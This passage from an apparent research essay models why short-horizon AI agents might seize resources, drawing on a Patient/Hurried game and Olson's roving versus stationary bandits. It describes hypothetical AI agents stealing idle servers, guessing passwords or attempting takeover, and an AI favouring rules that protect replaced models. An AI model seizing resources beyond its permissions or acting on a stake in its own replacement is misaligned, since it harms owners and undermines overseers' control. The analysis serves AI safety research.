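Wei Dai thought that even a one-time advantage could lose people much of the universe's potential value, if on reflection they would wish they had given the long term more weight. Christiano replied that he also worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future.

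### When seizure works

Suppose two actors, Patient and Hurried, each own 100 units of resources, which grow by 10 percent a year. Patient wants to have as much as possible ten years from now, and Hurried wants to have as much as possible tonight. Either can attack the other, with a 60 percent chance of success. A successful attacker gains half the victim's resources, and the fighting destroys the other half. An attacker that fails loses half its own resources, and the other actor loses nothing. Either way, the attack ruins something both rely on, such as a payment system, so neither side's resources grow afterward.

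An attacker expects to have 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 50, or 110 units.

| What happens | What Hurried expects to have tonight | What Patient expects to have in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 100 | 259 |
| It attacks the other | 110 | 110 |
| The other attacks it | 40 | 40 |

Hurried should attack, because 110 is more than 100. Patient has the same odds but would give up 259 units for 110. The lost growth doesn't affect Hurried's choice, just as a penalty after the deadline didn't affect the agent's choice in the paperclip model. With these numbers, attacking is worthwhile for any actor that looks less than a year ahead, since 100 units take a year to grow to 110.

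Patient can copy Hurried's strategy and would gain just as much influence from it, so the strategy-stealing assumption holds if it is only a claim about influence. But Patient would lose more than half of what it could have had by copying the attack, while Hurried loses nothing it cares about by attacking.

Patient might still attack out of fear. If Hurried attacks with probability q, Patient expects 259(1 − q) + 40q from waiting, which is more than the 110 it expects from attacking first as long as q is below about 68 percent. If Patient has no other protection and is almost sure that its rival is in a hurry, it should attack first, even though this destroys the growth it wanted to preserve.

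Both actors would do better if Patient had a good defense than if it struck first. If the defense kept Hurried's chance of success below 50 percent, Hurried would expect fewer than 100 units from an attack and would have no reason to attack. Patient could spend up to 57 of its 100 units on such a defense and still do better than by striking first. A patient actor can therefore use up much of its resources guarding against a hurried rival that never attacks.

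Symmetry arguments like Taylor's also work less well for destruction than for acquisition. An actor with 1 percent of the world's resources might be able to halt growth for everyone, and the owners of the other 99 percent can't cancel this out by halting growth too.

Patient holds back only because an attack does lasting damage. If growth continued after an attack, Patient could expect 285 units in ten years by attacking and 259 by keeping the peace, so it would attack too. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found a similar effect in a model of repeated conflict. The waste was greater when the agents valued the future more, when their resources could grow faster and when fighting was more effective.

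### Roving and stationary bandits

The way rulers treat the people they rob offers a human comparison. The economist Mancur Olson (1993) began *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* with a puzzle from 1920s China. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, yet most people there apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated.

Olson argues that a roving bandit has no stake in what his victims produce after he leaves, so he takes whatever he can. His victims then have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A stationary bandit can collect again next year, so he does better by taking only part of people's income, keeping other thieves away and paying for public goods that make his subjects more productive. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

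Olson's autocrat is still self-interested, and he sets taxes at whatever level brings in the most revenue. If that level is a third of all income, he will stop spending on public goods when another dollar would raise the nation's income by less than three dollars, although his subjects would benefit from more spending.

A ruler can turn from a stationary bandit into a roving one if his horizon shrinks. According to Olson, an autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it will yield that year. Suppose a workshop earns 10 units a year, the ruler taxes a third of this, and he could sell the tools for 40. Taxes bring him only 3.3 units a year, so they take 12 years to match the price of the tools. A ruler who expects to last longer than that can collect more by taxing the workshop than by selling its tools, and confiscating it would also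 discourage his other subjects from investing.

The closest test comes from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) studied villages where factions of the FDLR, a rebel group, had collected taxes since 2005, averaging about $65 per household a year. Armed groups attacked these villages half as often as others. In 2009, a military operation drove the rebels into the nearby forest, but the army was too weak to protect the villages it had retaken. A village's risk of an FDLR attack then rose from 7 to 24 percent a year, and the effect lasted four to five years.

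The rebels mostly came to steal. They avoided villages where soldiers were staying, which makes retaliation or reconquest an unlikely motive. One villager told the researchers that armed groups who don't control a village for long prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save".

The operation also deprived the rebels of income, which might have led them to pillage more regardless of their time horizon. But Henn and colleagues found that the FDLR pillaged villages it didn't control even before the operation, when it still collected taxes. This favors Olson's explanation.

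Stationary bandits also need something they can tax. In 2000, demand for a new game console helped push the price of the mineral coltan from $90 to $590 per kilogram. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so armed groups settled at the mines and taxed the output, as Sánchez de la Sierra found in *On the Origins of the State* (2018). Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose, they settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings. Households became better off when the stationary bandit was a popular militia or the Congolese army, but not when it was an outside group.

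Comparisons between countries give Olson some support. In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996) found that property and contract rights were more secure the longer an autocrat had been in power. They treat past tenure as a guide to expected tenure, since the risk of a coup attempt was 32 percent in an autocrat's first year and below 10 percent in most years after the sixth. *Property rights in dictatorships* reports that monarchies protect property better than other dictatorships, and attributes this partly to dynastic succession.

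Other results point the opposite way. Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014), in *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership*, cite evidence that property is less secure where governments change less often, and that economically successful autocracies replace their leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. They suggest that rulers who own businesses and expect to lose power want laws that will protect them afterward. In the terms used for AI agents, such a ruler's horizon of concern extends past his deadline. A ruler with no assets to protect has no such motive, and Polishchuk and Syunyaev don't expect a short tenure to restrain him. Similarly, an AI that expects a newer model to replace it has reason to support rules that protect older models, but only if it cares what happens after it is replaced.

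Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats a stationary bandit much like a profit-maximizing business, and names Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits. A ruler who wants something other than revenue may sacrifice his subjects for it, however long he expects to rule. The objection is especially relevant to AI because Olson's bandit spares people so he can tax their work, and a patient AI that could do all the work itself would lack that reason.

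### Trade when one side has only days left

Many economists would expect the two sides to reach a deal. Baliga and Sjostrom quote Brito and Intriligator's observation that both sides in a war would usually be better off if the expected loser paid the expected winner. Some people similarly argue that a powerful AI could become very rich by selling its work, without the risks of trying to take over. They also argue that it would have reason to respect people's property, because weakening property rights could expose it to theft by other AIs later.

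Much of this argument depends on the agent having time. An agent with three days left can't earn a fortune by honest work, doesn't care if the law is weaker next year, and gains nothing from a reputation for keeping its word. Its only remaining reason not to seize resources is the risk and waste of the fight itself, which may be considerable for a takeover but tiny for the theft of an idle server.

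Even so, a deal is possible in the example of Patient and Hurried. Hurried expects to gain only 10 units by attacking, while Patient would lose far more. If Hurried could make a binding promise not to attack, Patient could pay it slightly more than 10 units in return. Without one, Hurried could take the money and attack anyway, since nobody can punish it before tonight.

A larger payment can keep the peace without a promise, because it leaves Hurried with more to lose and less to gain from attacking. If Patient pays 20 units, Hurried would gain another 40 from a successful attack and lose 60 from a failed one. At a 60 percent chance of success, the expected gain and loss are both 24, so a slightly larger payment makes peace the better choice for Hurried. Patient keeps almost 80 units, which grow to about 207 in ten years. Hurried's lack of a reputation therefore doubles the payment needed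 for peace.

The method fails if Hurried would lose nothing from an unsuccessful attack, as when an agent tries a wrong password. Hurried would then have reason to attack as long as Patient had anything left to take.

Patient could also withhold payment until the last moment. It then wouldn't need to trust Hurried, since it would pay only if Hurried hadn't attacked. Hurried would have to trust Patient, but Patient has a reason to keep its promise if it expects to make other deals. Like any promise of later reward, the offer is useless unless the payment counts within Hurried's horizon, and some payments have to come well before the deadline. An agent that needs computing power for a calculation due at midnight couldn't use a server that arrived then, so the server's owner would have to offer the finished calculation instead.

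Rewarding one hurried actor may attract others. Henn and colleagues compared the military operation with a 2004 peace treaty that brought Congolese rebels into the national army. The treaty didn't increase violence in the affected villages in the short or medium term, but it encouraged new armed groups to form. If an owner rewards every agent that finds a password and doesn't use it, more agents will have reason to look for passwords. A patient owner might therefore refuse a deal to discourage later demands, even if it would lose more from a theft today than from the deal.

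Bargaining also takes time. An agent with a week left can ask for another server and wait for the answer, but if an agent runs short of computing power an hour before its deadline, everyone who could approve the request may be asleep. Developers could make honest requests more useful to hurried agents by automatically approving small, temporary loans of computing power at any hour.
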